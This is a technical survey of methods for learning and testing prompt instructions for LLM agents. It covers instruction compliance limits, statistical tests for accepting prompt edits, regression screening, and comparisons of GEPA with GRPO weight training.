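Error patterns seem to help a lot when used alone, but the prompt containing them also includes an instruction to outline the solution steps. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 69.5% on AQuA-RAT, so about half of the gain there may come from that instruction rather than from memory. It scored only 35.5% on Gaokao MathQA, so it can't explain the gain on that set. Adding error patterns to prompts that already had the templates produced about three more correct answers on each set, and all the results come from a single run.

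Neither paper tests the other's main idea. Liang and colleagues have no version that rewrites a pattern after every failure, and Zhang and colleagues have none that checks a rewrite against old cases. A builder can easily combine the two ideas by storing instructions as separate entries, keeping the failures that led to each one, and changing an entry only when a new failure requires it. A rewrite can also break an output format rule, which is another reason to edit as little as possible.

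### Always in the prompt or retrieved when needed

An instruction can stay in the role prompt permanently, or the system can retrieve it when it seems relevant to a question. MemAPO does both. It includes every error pattern in every prompt, but for each question it retrieves only the three most similar templates from a store of at most 30. Accuracy on both maths datasets rose as the number of retrieved templates increased to three, then declined as more were added.

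Retrieval keeps the prompt short, but it can fail to find a relevant instruction. The equation √(x + 7) = x − 5 contains no words about squaring or extra solutions, so its vector may not be close to that of an instruction about them. To match them, the system needs a description of the question, such as "equations with a root or a logarithm", rather than of the mistake. MemAPO's templates and M2Note's notes both have a field for this.

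A model can also choose which notes to read. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) gives the model a folder of text files and tools to list, read, write and edit them. Before starting a task, the model lists the file names and opens those that look relevant. After receiving feedback, it writes down the general principle, either in a new file or by editing an old one. The model also handles duplicates and contradictions, since it can see the old note when it edits the file. This method needs no embeddings, but it relies on good file names, and Gallego expects trouble once there are thousands of files.

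The tests used writing tasks with detailed scoring rubrics that the writer couldn't see. After two rounds of feedback, three models with memory matched or beat versions that criticised and rewrote every answer using the rubric. In a longer run of 12 tasks of mixed types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 built up eight files and scored 0.78 on the final tasks of each type, compared with 0.52 without memory.

These are large gains, but the model without memory also received no feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The feedback also came from a judge that used the same rubric for scoring, so the model learned from the notes what this judge scores highly. That is a good use of memory in writing tasks, but it provides little evidence about reasoning. A useful comparison for a builder would be between putting the same eight files into every prompt and letting the model choose which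 files to read.

Caching can offset much of the cost of long instruction lists. ACE's lists more than doubled the input on AppWorld, from about 172,000 tokens per task to 366,000. But model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached, which can include an unchanging list at the start of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. Retrieved instructions change from question to question, so they should come after the fixed part of the prompt.

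This suggests that an instruction belongs in the permanent prompt if it applies to most questions, or if the need for it isn't clear from the question. Retrieval suits instructions with an obvious trigger, such as the name of a tool or a type of document.

### How compliance falls as instructions multiply

A permanent list can't grow forever, because models follow each instruction less reliably as more are added. Even if reliability stayed constant, the chance of following all of them would fall. If a model follows each of k instructions with probability p, and failures are independent, then

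P(all k followed) = pᵏ

For p^k to be at least 90%, k can be at most ln 0.9 / ln p. That allows 21 instructions at p = 0.995, 10 at p = 0.99 and 5 at p = 0.98.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures are in fact nearly independent. She gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the answers by program. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of meeting every constraint at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus did so at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer. The average pass rate for a single constraint was close to

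72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

which gives about 41% at k = 8. The models met all eight constraints 5.7% of the time. Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%, so the simple formula fails for the averages, probably because they mix strong and weak models. Planning before writing didn't help. Self-correction and taking the best of five attempts each bought only one or two more constraints.

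Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used easier rules and more of them. Five were about length and layout, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
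| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

If failures are independent, Sonnet 5's figures imply that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Small drops in reliability on each rule therefore greatly reduce the chance of following all of them. Eliav recommends redesigning the prompt at around 40 rules instead of polishing the wording, for example by splitting the rules across several turns or moving some into a separate check. That is sensible, though he didn't test whether splitting helps. *AGENTIF* (2025), which uses long instructions for agents, also found that performance generally falls as instructions get longer and include more constraints, and suggests dividing the task.

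The number of rules a model can handle also depends on how often they apply. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini replace certain words in a meaningless text, with one rule per word. It could handle 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Because the model is old, the roughly twofold difference is more useful than the exact numbers.

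Most learned instructions come into play only some of the time. An instruction about percentages asks nothing of the solver in a geometry problem, whereas a word limit applies to every essay. Long lists can also work well, as ACE's results show. The number to limit is therefore how many instructions apply to a typical question, not how many are in the list. The measurements support these rough limits for a strong current model:

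- Up to about 10 instructions that apply to the same question should be safe if each is simple. For demanding ones, such as keeping every sentence longer than the last, 5 is more realistic.
- At 20, it is time to check which ones the solver skips.
- At 40, some should move to retrieval, to another agent or into code. A program can enforce a word limit without any instruction at all.

These limits apply to compliance with the instructions, and accuracy may decline less. A solver that skips the check for extra solutions still gets the right answer when there are none. If CAP-CoT's limit K applies to each update, it doesn't limit the total number of instructions.

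Token limits are harder to set. Zhang and colleagues capped ACE's list at 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens on FiNER and got 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%, so raising the cap didn't help there. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a follow-up that also learns how to build the list, produced lists of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. It reports better results than earlier methods with fewer tokens.

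Anyone measuring compliance on their own task would do better to check it with a program where possible. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on language models as judges. In the paper's own tests with ten instructions, according to Kutomanov, a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers and a program passed 21.3%.

Placement is worth testing too. Eliav put the same 160 rules either in the system prompt, which the developer sets, or in the user's message. Moving them to the user's message raised compliance with individual rules by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Markdown and plain text performed about equally for most models, but with 40 rules, Gemini Flash scored 18.1 points lower when the rules were in flowing prose than when they were in plain text.

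### Choosing the role prompt

When a system has several agents, each with its own role prompt, a failure in the final answer doesn't show which prompt to change. In CAP-CoT, every comment names the chain it refers to, which is enough to identify the prompt because the solver and the challenger work separately. Identifying the prompt is harder when agents pass work to each other. In a typical system for HotpotQA questions, one agent summarises the first search results, a second writes a follow-up query, a third summarises the new results and a fourth answers.

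Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGrad*, find the right prompt by experiment:

1. Run the system on training questions and collect the failures.
2. Add a hint to the last agent's prompt and run that agent again. The hint contains the correct answer, or the conditions it has to meet, along with a description of the task and the roles.
3. If the final answer is now right, the lesson goes to this agent. If not, remove the hint and try the agent before it, rerunning everything downstream, and continue back to the first agent.
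4. Compare the chosen agent's outputs with and without the hint, and have a model describe how the prompt should change to produce the better one.
5. Group similar lessons for the same agent, write one general lesson per group and edit the prompt accordingly.
6. Keep the edit if it improves results on the failures in the group and then on separate validation questions.

Step 5 does the grouping with a single model call instead of embeddings. The suggested minimum group size cycles through five, three and one, so the system alternates between broad and narrow lessons. The system uses the hints only during training.

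Across five benchmarks, a hint to one agent fixed 186 of 244 failures. Giving hints to all the agents fixed 190, so changing several prompts together was rarely necessary. With GPT-5 mini, AgentGrad improved the average score by 11.8 points over the original prompts, compared with 9.2 for GEPA. In the ablation, finding the right agent alone added 1.4 points on HotpotQA and 3.8 on PUPA, a test of protecting private information. Using the corrected output to write the lesson and grouping similar lessons brought the total gains to 6.0 and 9.4 points.

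In step 2, an agent that is given the correct answer may just repeat it, and the last agent is tried first. Suppose a question asks for the population of Madeira, and the first summary gives the population of one parish instead. The answering agent could copy the right number from the hint, and the lesson would be added to the wrong prompt. Chu and colleagues claim only that correcting the chosen agent is enough to fix the failure, not that this agent caused it. In their HotpotQA system, the procedure did reach the first agent, whose new prompt warns against confusing a parish with the whole archipelago. Even so, a builder who copies the method should check that the corrected output follows from the agent's original input.

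That check also gives a rule for placing a lesson by hand: it belongs in the prompt of the earliest agent that had the information to avoid the mistake. Here that agent is the summariser, whose input showed that the figure was for a parish. Copying the lesson into the other role prompts would create duplicates that a search within one prompt can't find.

The HotpotQA prompts also show why lists for different models should stay separate. For the same summarising role, GPT-5 mini's optimised prompt includes "Never answer from memory", while Qwen3-8B's tells the model to fill gaps with general knowledge. Each prompt passed validation with its own model. Merging the two lists would produce another pair like D and E.

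### When the failure is the benchmark's fault

AgentGrad's search assumes that some agent could have answered correctly. But sometimes the task or its grader is broken, and then no instruction is worth learning. Hu's master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (July 2026), studies this problem when the agent sees each task only once.

Hu first gave the part of ACE that writes the instruction list its own memory, so it could learn across tasks to write better entries. Neither of the two versions reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer list and did worse. The longer list may have caused the drop, but the two versions also differed in other ways, and Hu treats the drop only as a possible drawback of letting a prompt grow unchecked.

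Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with a wider variety of tools and tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents that learned nothing. AppWorld's tasks are closely related and reuse the same apps, so old lessons have more chances to be useful there than on Toolathlon. This may explain the difference, but the experiment can't confirm it.

To look for other causes, Hu audited 74 tasks that agents often failed, using an automated process that examined the benchmark's internals and the agents' actions. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and evidence of an agent mistake in 35. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, the result doesn't mean that most of Toolathlon is defective. But a system like ACE learns from frequent failures, and for 39 of these tasks the audit found no agent mistake to correct. Before adding an instruction based on a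 failure, a builder should check that the grader passes an answer known to be right.

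## Testing an instruction before keeping it

With a sound grader, a builder can test a new instruction by running the solver on the same questions with and without it and checking which answers change. The hard parts are choosing the questions and telling a real gain from luck.

### The procedure

The labelled questions go into three separate sets, for writing instructions, for selecting them and for a final test. Near-copies, such as one problem with two sets of numbers, belong in the same set. Then:

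1. Run the current prompt on the writing questions, collect the failures and write an instruction from them.
2. Run the current prompt and the edited one on the selection questions, with the same model, settings and token limit.
3. Count the wrong answers that the edit repaired and the right ones that it broke.
4. Keep the edit if repairs outnumber breakages by more than chance would explain. If the breakages have something in common, revise the instruction and test it again, preferably on fresh questions. Otherwise, reject it.
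5. After the last edit, run the original prompt and the final one on the final test questions, and report that result.

If a builder goes back to editing after seeing the result of step 5, the final test has become another selection set, and the builder will need new questions for the next final test.

Suppose an edit repairs 14 answers out of 200 and breaks 8. The net change is (14 − 8) / 200, or +3 points. The other 178 answers stayed right or stayed wrong, so they don't favour either prompt. If the edit made no real difference, each of the 22 changed answers would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, is

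p = 2 × P(at least 14 heads in 22 tosses) = 2 × 0.143 ≈ 0.29

This is the exact paired sign test, or McNemar's exact test, which *FutureBench* (2026) uses to compare prompts. A useless edit would produce a split this uneven more than a quarter of the time, so the gain could easily be noise. An edit with six repairs and no breakages would also produce a net gain of 3 points, but with a p-value of 0.03.

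The builder should still read the eight breakages. If five of them are simple-interest problems, the instruction probably lacks an exception, and revising it makes more sense than throwing it away.

### How many questions would settle it

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs. With g for the gain worth detecting and c for the share of answers that change, it comes to

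N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − g²) / g²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size g if it exists. In the example, g = 0.03 and c = 22/200 = 0.11, which gives about 950 questions. Other values show how quickly the requirement grows for small gains:

| Gain to detect | If 5% of answers change | If 11% of answers change |
|---|---|---|
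| 1 point | 3,900 | 8,600 |
| 2 points | 970 | 2,150 |
| 3 points | 430 | 950 |
| 5 points | 150 | 340 |

If the proportions from the example held on 600 questions, giving 42 repairs and 24 breakages, p would be about 0.04. But the observed 3-point gain is a noisy estimate, so it is safer to decide in advance what gain would be worth having and use enough questions to detect it.

The formula assumes the questions are independent. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to six. Fifty questions from one template therefore provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

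Answers also vary from run to run. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates this variation from the luck of which questions are in the test. If each prompt answers every question K times, the variance of the measured difference is

(V_questions + V_answers / K) / N

where V_questions is the variance in the true difference from question to question and V_answers is the variance from repeated answers. The second is usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 8 points for a significant paired result from single answers, but only by 2 to 4 points once averaging has removed most of the answer noise. For a fixed number of calls, new questions reduce the variance more than repeats do, because they shrink both terms. Repeats are for when labelled questions run out. The sign test doesn't apply directly to averages,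 but a builder can resample the questions a few thousand times and see how much the average difference moves.

### Testing many edits on the same questions

Prompt optimisers usually keep any edit that raises the score on the selection questions. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tests this rule by applying it repeatedly to the same 40 questions. The solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, answering school maths problems with some randomness, and no large improvement was available. Each run accepted 13 to 21 edits, of which 72% to 100% brought no gain on a separate set of 120 questions. The smallest model finished 4.9 points below its starting score.

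PACE replaces the rule with a betting game. The stake starts at 1, grows by half for each repair and shrinks by half for each breakage, and the system accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. A useless edit is no more likely to repair an answer than to break one, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the builder checks. Eight repairs in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). The edit with 14 repairs and 8 breakages ends at about 1.1, and at that ratio the stake would hardly grow on a longer test. Betting a quarter of the stake instead of half would typically reach 20 after about 80 changed answers, which takes about 730 questions, so a builder who expects small gains should bet less.

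In the experiments, the betting rule accepted fewer than one edit per run when there was nothing to gain. When the starting prompt contained one very harmful instruction, the rule accepted only the edit that removed that instruction. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well in that case. When the starting prompt had a milder handicap, the betting rule recovered 14 of the 18 points that the plain rule gained. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so a run that tests 100 useless edits could still accept about five.

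When several candidates are ready at once, Holm's correction limits the risk of any false positive across the group. The builder sorts the p-values, compares the smallest of five with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) combines this correction with the exact paired test to compare models.

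### Protecting answers that were already right

A breakage may matter more than a repair, because users have come to rely on the old answer. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, build this into the decision. Their system accepts an edit only if it passes three checks:

- repairs − λ × breakages is positive, where λ is at least 1
- the share of repairs among the changed answers is significantly above λ / (1 + λ)
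- the edit breaks no more than a set share of the answers that were right before

With λ = 2, the example edit scores 14 − 16 = −2 and fails at once.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four models on five benchmarks, using the same optimiser to propose edits throughout. Under the plain rule, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the answers that had been right. Their rule reduced breakage in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and eliminated it in 13. It also raised the final score by 8.7 points on average. Counting repairs and breakages without the significance test achieved 6.2 of those points, so a builder who skips the test can still get much of the benefit.

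Saved regression tests protect specific cases by checking old behaviour after every change. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) attach eight such tests by default to each skill, a reusable file of instructions and code. A model writes the tests from past runs. Some check the answer, while others check an intermediate step or the absence of a known mistake. For the rule about extra solutions, one test could require the answer 5 to √(x − 1) = x − 3, and another could require the solver to substitute its candidate solutions back into the equation. After an edit meant to shorten the written working, the solver might pass the first test and fail the second.

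An edit is accepted if it passes every test and rejected if it has too many critical failures. Otherwise, it returns to the editor for a limited number of repairs. Across four editing methods and three benchmarks, this procedure raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered it on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Keeping the tests fixed while the editor makes repairs also matters, because harmful versions got through at a rate of 9% with fixed tests and 24% with tests written to suit the edit under review.

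### Whether an edit repairs its own failure

The net change doesn't show whether the critique had anything to do with the gain. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, shows an editor, the model that rewrites the instruction list, one randomly chosen failure and takes three measurements on the result:

- **Directedness** is 1 if the edit repairs the failure shown and 0 if not, minus the share of the other failures that it repairs. An edit that repairs its target and 9 of 36 other failures scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
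- **Category-level spread** is the share of other failures repaired in the target's category, minus the share repaired elsewhere.
- **Net change** is the same measure as in the 14-to-8 example.

Choosing the target at random ensures that, on average, it is no easier to repair than the other failures. Directedness alone doesn't make an edit good. An edit that removes a cause shared by all the failures repairs them equally and scores zero on directedness, though it may be the best edit available.

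In study 1, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions in six categories and then rewrote its own instructions. It did this from two starting points. The clean list had three sensible lines. The other list added three bad rules: round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, write counts in words, and answer navigation questions with "Returns" or "Does not return". These are the averages for edits based on one failure and its correct answer:

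| | Clean list | List with bad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the edit | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Shown failure repaired | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Other failures repaired | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Right answers broken | 31% | 11% |
| Net change (points) | −19.0 | +5.4 |
| Edits that raised accuracy | 4 of 27 | 21 of 28 |

The edits to the clean list were clearly directed, but each repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 right answers. When a list already produces 143 right answers out of 180, an edit that repairs only its target avoids lowering the score only if it breaks at most one of those answers, or 0.7%. Edits repaired other failures in the target's category only when bad rules had given many failures a common cause.

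Showing the editor a failure was still better than asking for a blind rewrite. Edits made without any evidence lowered the clean list's accuracy by 35.4 points, and edits made knowing only the name of a weak category lowered it by 38.4 points.

Most of the broken answers had length or format problems. In 30% the solver reached the 512-token limit before answering, in 16% it used another format, and in 12% it finished without an answer line. The clean list had included an instruction to keep the reasoning under 150 words and end with "Answer:" and the result. The nine edits that kept this instruction lost 4.9 points on average, while the 18 that rewrote it lost 26.0. The edits may have differed in other ways too, but a second check also suggests that length and format mattered. When He let the solver finish its truncated answers and accepted other answer formats, the loss shrank from 19.0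 points to 9.8.

The editor was also poor at fixing bad rules. A rule about writing counts in words led the solver to answer "five" when the key had "5". In six of 12 such cases, the editor wrongly claimed that the solver had failed to follow the rule. None of the 12 edits undid the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly. The editor's prompt told it to keep the format rules, but even in a follow-up that allowed it to change them, only one edit in 11 solved the problem.

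### The second study, with the format rules protected

For study 2, He wrote down the hypotheses and the analysis in advance and used separate questions for writing the instructions (180), selecting them (180) and the final test (240). The instruction list had seven sections, one general and one for each category. A program appended the rules on length and answer format, so the editor couldn't change them. Study 2 used Phi-4-mini, a small model from another family, in addition to Qwen3-4B.

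This time, the editor was given the target failure, a matched failure from the same category, or a failure from another category. For Qwen3-4B, giving it the target raised the repair rate by 20.0 percentage points compared with a matched failure (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, the increase was 6.7 points and not significant.

The edits did much less damage than in study 1. Qwen3-4B's edits broke 5% to 7% of the right answers on the final test, and edits to the clean list lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The two studies differ in several ways, so protecting the format may not explain all of the improvement, but it is worth doing because it takes almost no effort.

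He also tested a tool-using agent that ran on Qwen3-4B and wrote short programs to answer questions about a shop's orders. The editor could change the agent's helper functions, some of which contained planted bugs. The next table gives the share of targets repaired and the net change on the final test, in points. "One section" means the editor could change only the relevant section of the list or, for the tool agent, one helper function or its guide.

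| Failure shown | Qwen3-4B, whole list | Qwen3-4B, one section | Tool agent, everything | Tool agent, one section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 60% / +1.3 | 69% / +1.8 | 15% / +4.4 | 56% / +11.2 |
| Same category | 47% / +1.4 | 41% / +1.6 | 18% / +4.9 | 54% / +11.1 |
| Another category | 26% / +1.0 | 31% / +1.9 | 6% / +5.1 | 17% / +6.6 |

For Qwen3-4B, showing the editor a relevant failure more than doubled repairs of the target but hardly affected accuracy on new questions. This fits Melcer and colleagues' finding that false labels did little harm. The gains on new questions came from lists with a planted rounding rule, where one edit could repair many answers. In the tool agent, a failure from the same category was as useful as the target because failures within a category shared a cause. Even without planted bugs, the agent gained 9.8 points when the editor saw the target and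 knew where to edit, mainly because the edits fixed systematic errors such as comparing dollars with cents.

Restricting an edit to one section didn't always make it safer. Compared with rewriting the whole list, it broke 0.6 points fewer right answers for Qwen3-4B but 2.4 points more for Phi-4-mini. In the tool agent, it broke 4.5 points more but still gained more overall, partly because half of the unrestricted rewrites left the agent unchanged. The restriction also pointed the editor to the section to fix. When Qwen3-4B was given a failure from another category but could edit only the arithmetic section, its edits corrected 65% of the test answers that the rounding rule had made wrong, compared with 8% for rewrites of the whole list.

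Small differences in these results need caution because accuracy also changed when only the blank space in the starting lists did. Across ten such versions of each list, the change ranged from −0.4 to +1.7 points for Qwen3-4B and from −1.7 to +4.2 for Phi-4-mini. A builder can run the same check by adding a few spaces or line breaks to the current prompt and counting the changes in the results. An edit that improves results no more than these spacing changes do isn't worth keeping.

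### Screening and repeated edits

He's version of regression screening allows up to three attempts at an edit and keeps the first that doesn't lower the selection score. The next table shows how screening affected final test accuracy, in points. For the localised edits, the editor first chose which section to change.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rewrite | +1.2 | +2.4 |
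| Whole rewrite, screened | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Localised edit | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Localised edit, screened | +3.7 | +3.2 |

Screening helped Phi-4-mini's localised edits most, cutting breakage from 15.0% to 7.9%. Because screening discards bad edits without improving the editor, edit quality is worth recording both before and after screening. With Qwen3-4B, the whole advantage of localised edits came from the list with the rounding rule. On the clean list, every method lowered accuracy slightly.

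The advantage also disappeared over longer runs. After eight rounds of editing that started from the list with the rounding rule, accuracy had risen by 14.5 points with whole rewrites and 13.3 with localised edits, while GEPA gained 14.4 on a similar budget. All three methods removed the bad rule. Starting from the clean list, accuracy changed by +0.4, +0.6 and −0.3 points. There were only four to eight runs of each kind, so small differences between the methods could have gone unnoticed.

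A score can rise over many rounds even if the edits fix the failures they target no more often than chance. One analysis examined the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and an archive keeps the working versions as starting points for later ones. Of 145 modifications, 12 (8.3%) repaired the failure that prompted them, while chance alone would have produced about 16. The same agents repaired 11.6% of their other failures. A true advantage of 8 percentage points for the targeted failures would have been statistically significant about 89% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely.

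The system's design may explain the absence of an effect. One model read the log of a failure and had to propose an improvement that wasn't specific to that failure. The agent that then changed the code never saw the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of whole files. A typical code change in that run fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

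He then simulated the process with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help. With selection alone, the best simulated agent typically solved 51% of the tasks, against 50% in the real run. A builder therefore can't take a rising curve as evidence that the critiques are any good, though the simulation doesn't prove that selection caused all of the improvement in the real run.

### When a prompt has something to gain

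In study 2, whether there was something to fix mattered more than which method was used. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran six optimisers on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku, and 49% of the 72 optimised prompts scored below the plain starting prompt. On one task, however, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. They conclude that optimisation helps only when the model can produce a useful output format but doesn't do so by default.

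Results were worse on Amazon's Nova Lite, where the optimised prompt scored lower in 14 of 24 combinations of method and task and higher in seven. All but two of the differences were about two points or less, so many may be noise. The tasks include summarising news articles and answering ordinary users' requests, so the coin-flip figure may not apply to mathematics or logic. The planted rounding rule fits the pattern, since the model could already do the arithmetic.

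Zhang and colleagues propose running a ten-minute test of how much room there is for improvement before paying for a search. A builder can do something similar by writing the best format instruction they can by hand and trying it on a few dozen questions. The researchers also propose an $80 test of whether two agents' prompts need joint tuning, which pairs ten prompts for one agent with ten for the other and checks whether the best choice for one depends on the other. They found no significant dependence in any of their systems (p > 0.52), so tuning one prompt at a time is a reasonable default.

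The hand-written prompt should stay in the comparison. *MAGE* (2026) reports that, with only 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimiser that learns by reflecting on failures.

### A checklist of failures

Some failures are easy to spot by reading the edit. In study 1, the editor was told not to mention the question or its answer, but one revised list still contained the line "Answer: 11", copied from the question it had just seen. Yi and colleagues also tried withholding the expected answer during repairs, so that the editor had no answer to copy. Other failures show up only when you compare the answers from before and after the edit.

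| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The editor copied an answer into the prompt | A number, name or option letter from a writing question appears in the new text | Search each edit for the answers the editor saw, and rewrite the instruction without them |
| The edit changed the format or length rules | Sound reasoning with no answer line, or answers that stop at the token limit | Have a program append these rules, outside the editable text |
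| The gain was luck | Repairs barely outnumber breakages, or the gain vanishes on the final test | Test on more questions, or reject the edit |
| The selection set is worn out | The system keeps accepting small edits while accuracy on fresh questions stays flat | Replace the selection questions and use a stricter test |
| The instruction is too broad | Breakages cluster in one type of question | Add an exception and save the broken questions as regression tests |
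| The instruction is too narrow | It repairs its own question and almost nothing else | Wait for more failures with the same cause |
| An old rule causes the failure | The critique blames the solver for ignoring a rule that it followed | Test the prompt with the old rule removed |
| The solver ignores the instruction | Hardly more answers change than after adding blank space | Check compliance, then reword the instruction or drop it |
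| The starting prompt was poor | One hand-written line achieves the same gain | Compare the edit with the better prompt |
| The grader is wrong | It rejects an answer known to be right | Fix the grader before learning anything from the failure |

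## Where prompt instructions match or beat weight training

In several published comparisons, editing the prompt raised scores more than training the weights did, and with far fewer rollouts. The main weight-training method in these comparisons is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning. The set-ups matter as much as the scores, because a win over GRPO means little if the researchers applied it poorly or started it from a weaker model.

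### What one rollout can teach

GRPO scores a group of answers to the same question and turns the rewards into advantages, as in the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes a set-up in which every token in an answer shares the same advantage. If a solution goes wrong only at step 8, training also makes steps 1 to 7 less likely, and it takes many more rollouts to show that those steps were sound. A group provides no signal if every answer gets the same reward. For a solver that is right 90% of the time, this happens in about 43% of groups of eight (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

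A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information. A critique of the same rollout can identify the faulty step, the missing document or the broken format rule, so a prompt edit can address the cause after a single failure. But much of what a critique contains may never make it into the instruction. Melcer and colleagues' prompts performed almost as well when the critic was given false labels, which would be surprising if the details of each critique mattered much.

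### How GEPA searches for a prompt

GEPA ("Genetic-Pareto") is a competing method in several of the experiments above. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) present it in *GEPA* as an alternative to GRPO that learns from written reflection. An earlier version, *GEPA* (2025), appeared as a preprint in July 2025.

The method needs training questions to learn from and validation questions for choosing between prompts. It then works as follows:

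1. Put the original prompt in a pool and score it on every validation question.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool. If the system has several role prompts, choose the next one in turn for editing.
3. Run the system on three training questions. Record its reasoning, any tool output and the grader's comments.
4. Show these records and the current instructions to a model, and ask it for new instructions.
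5. Run the edited version on the small batch. If it doesn't beat its parent, discard it. Otherwise, score it on all the validation questions and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the version with the best average validation score.

The grader's comments in step 3 can be specific. On HotpotQA, they list the relevant documents the system has not yet found at each stage. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys constraints such as mentioning a word at least three times, they list which constraints the answer met and which it missed.

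CAP-CoT removes the details of the question, while GEPA's request in step 4 tells the model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and include it, along with any general strategy. This suits tasks where the same facts recur, but it also makes an answer more likely to end up in the prompt.

The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how step 2 picks a prompt. Suppose the pool contains three prompts, and 1 marks a validation question that the prompt got right:

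| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

GEPA drops C because A does as well on question 3 and better elsewhere. It keeps B, the only prompt that solves question 4. GEPA is more likely to pick A, which is best on more questions, but it sometimes picks B, whose instructions may contain something that A's lack. A simpler search that always edits the prompt with the best average would never return to B. In an ablation, GEPA's rule beat this simpler one by 6.4 points on average. However, the much simpler editing loops from He did about as well as GEPA when the main task was to remove one bad rule.

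GEPA has an optional merging step for systems with several role prompts. If one version has a better prompt for writing search queries and another version with the same ancestor has a better prompt for writing the final answer, GEPA can copy both prompts unchanged into a new version. Across four tasks, merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 67.0 to 68.7 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 61.3 to 57.6. A builder should therefore test a merged version like any other edit.

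### GEPA and GRPO, task by task

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. HotpotQA, IFBench and PUPA, the privacy test, have already come up. HoVer asks the system to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. These are the scores on test questions:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's margin over GRPO | GEPA's rollouts |
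|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 | 6,438 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 | 6,858 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 | 2,157 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 | 678 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. The often-repeated claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA won by the equivalent of only about eight of the 294 test questions. GEPA's largest wins came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the grader's comments list missing documents.

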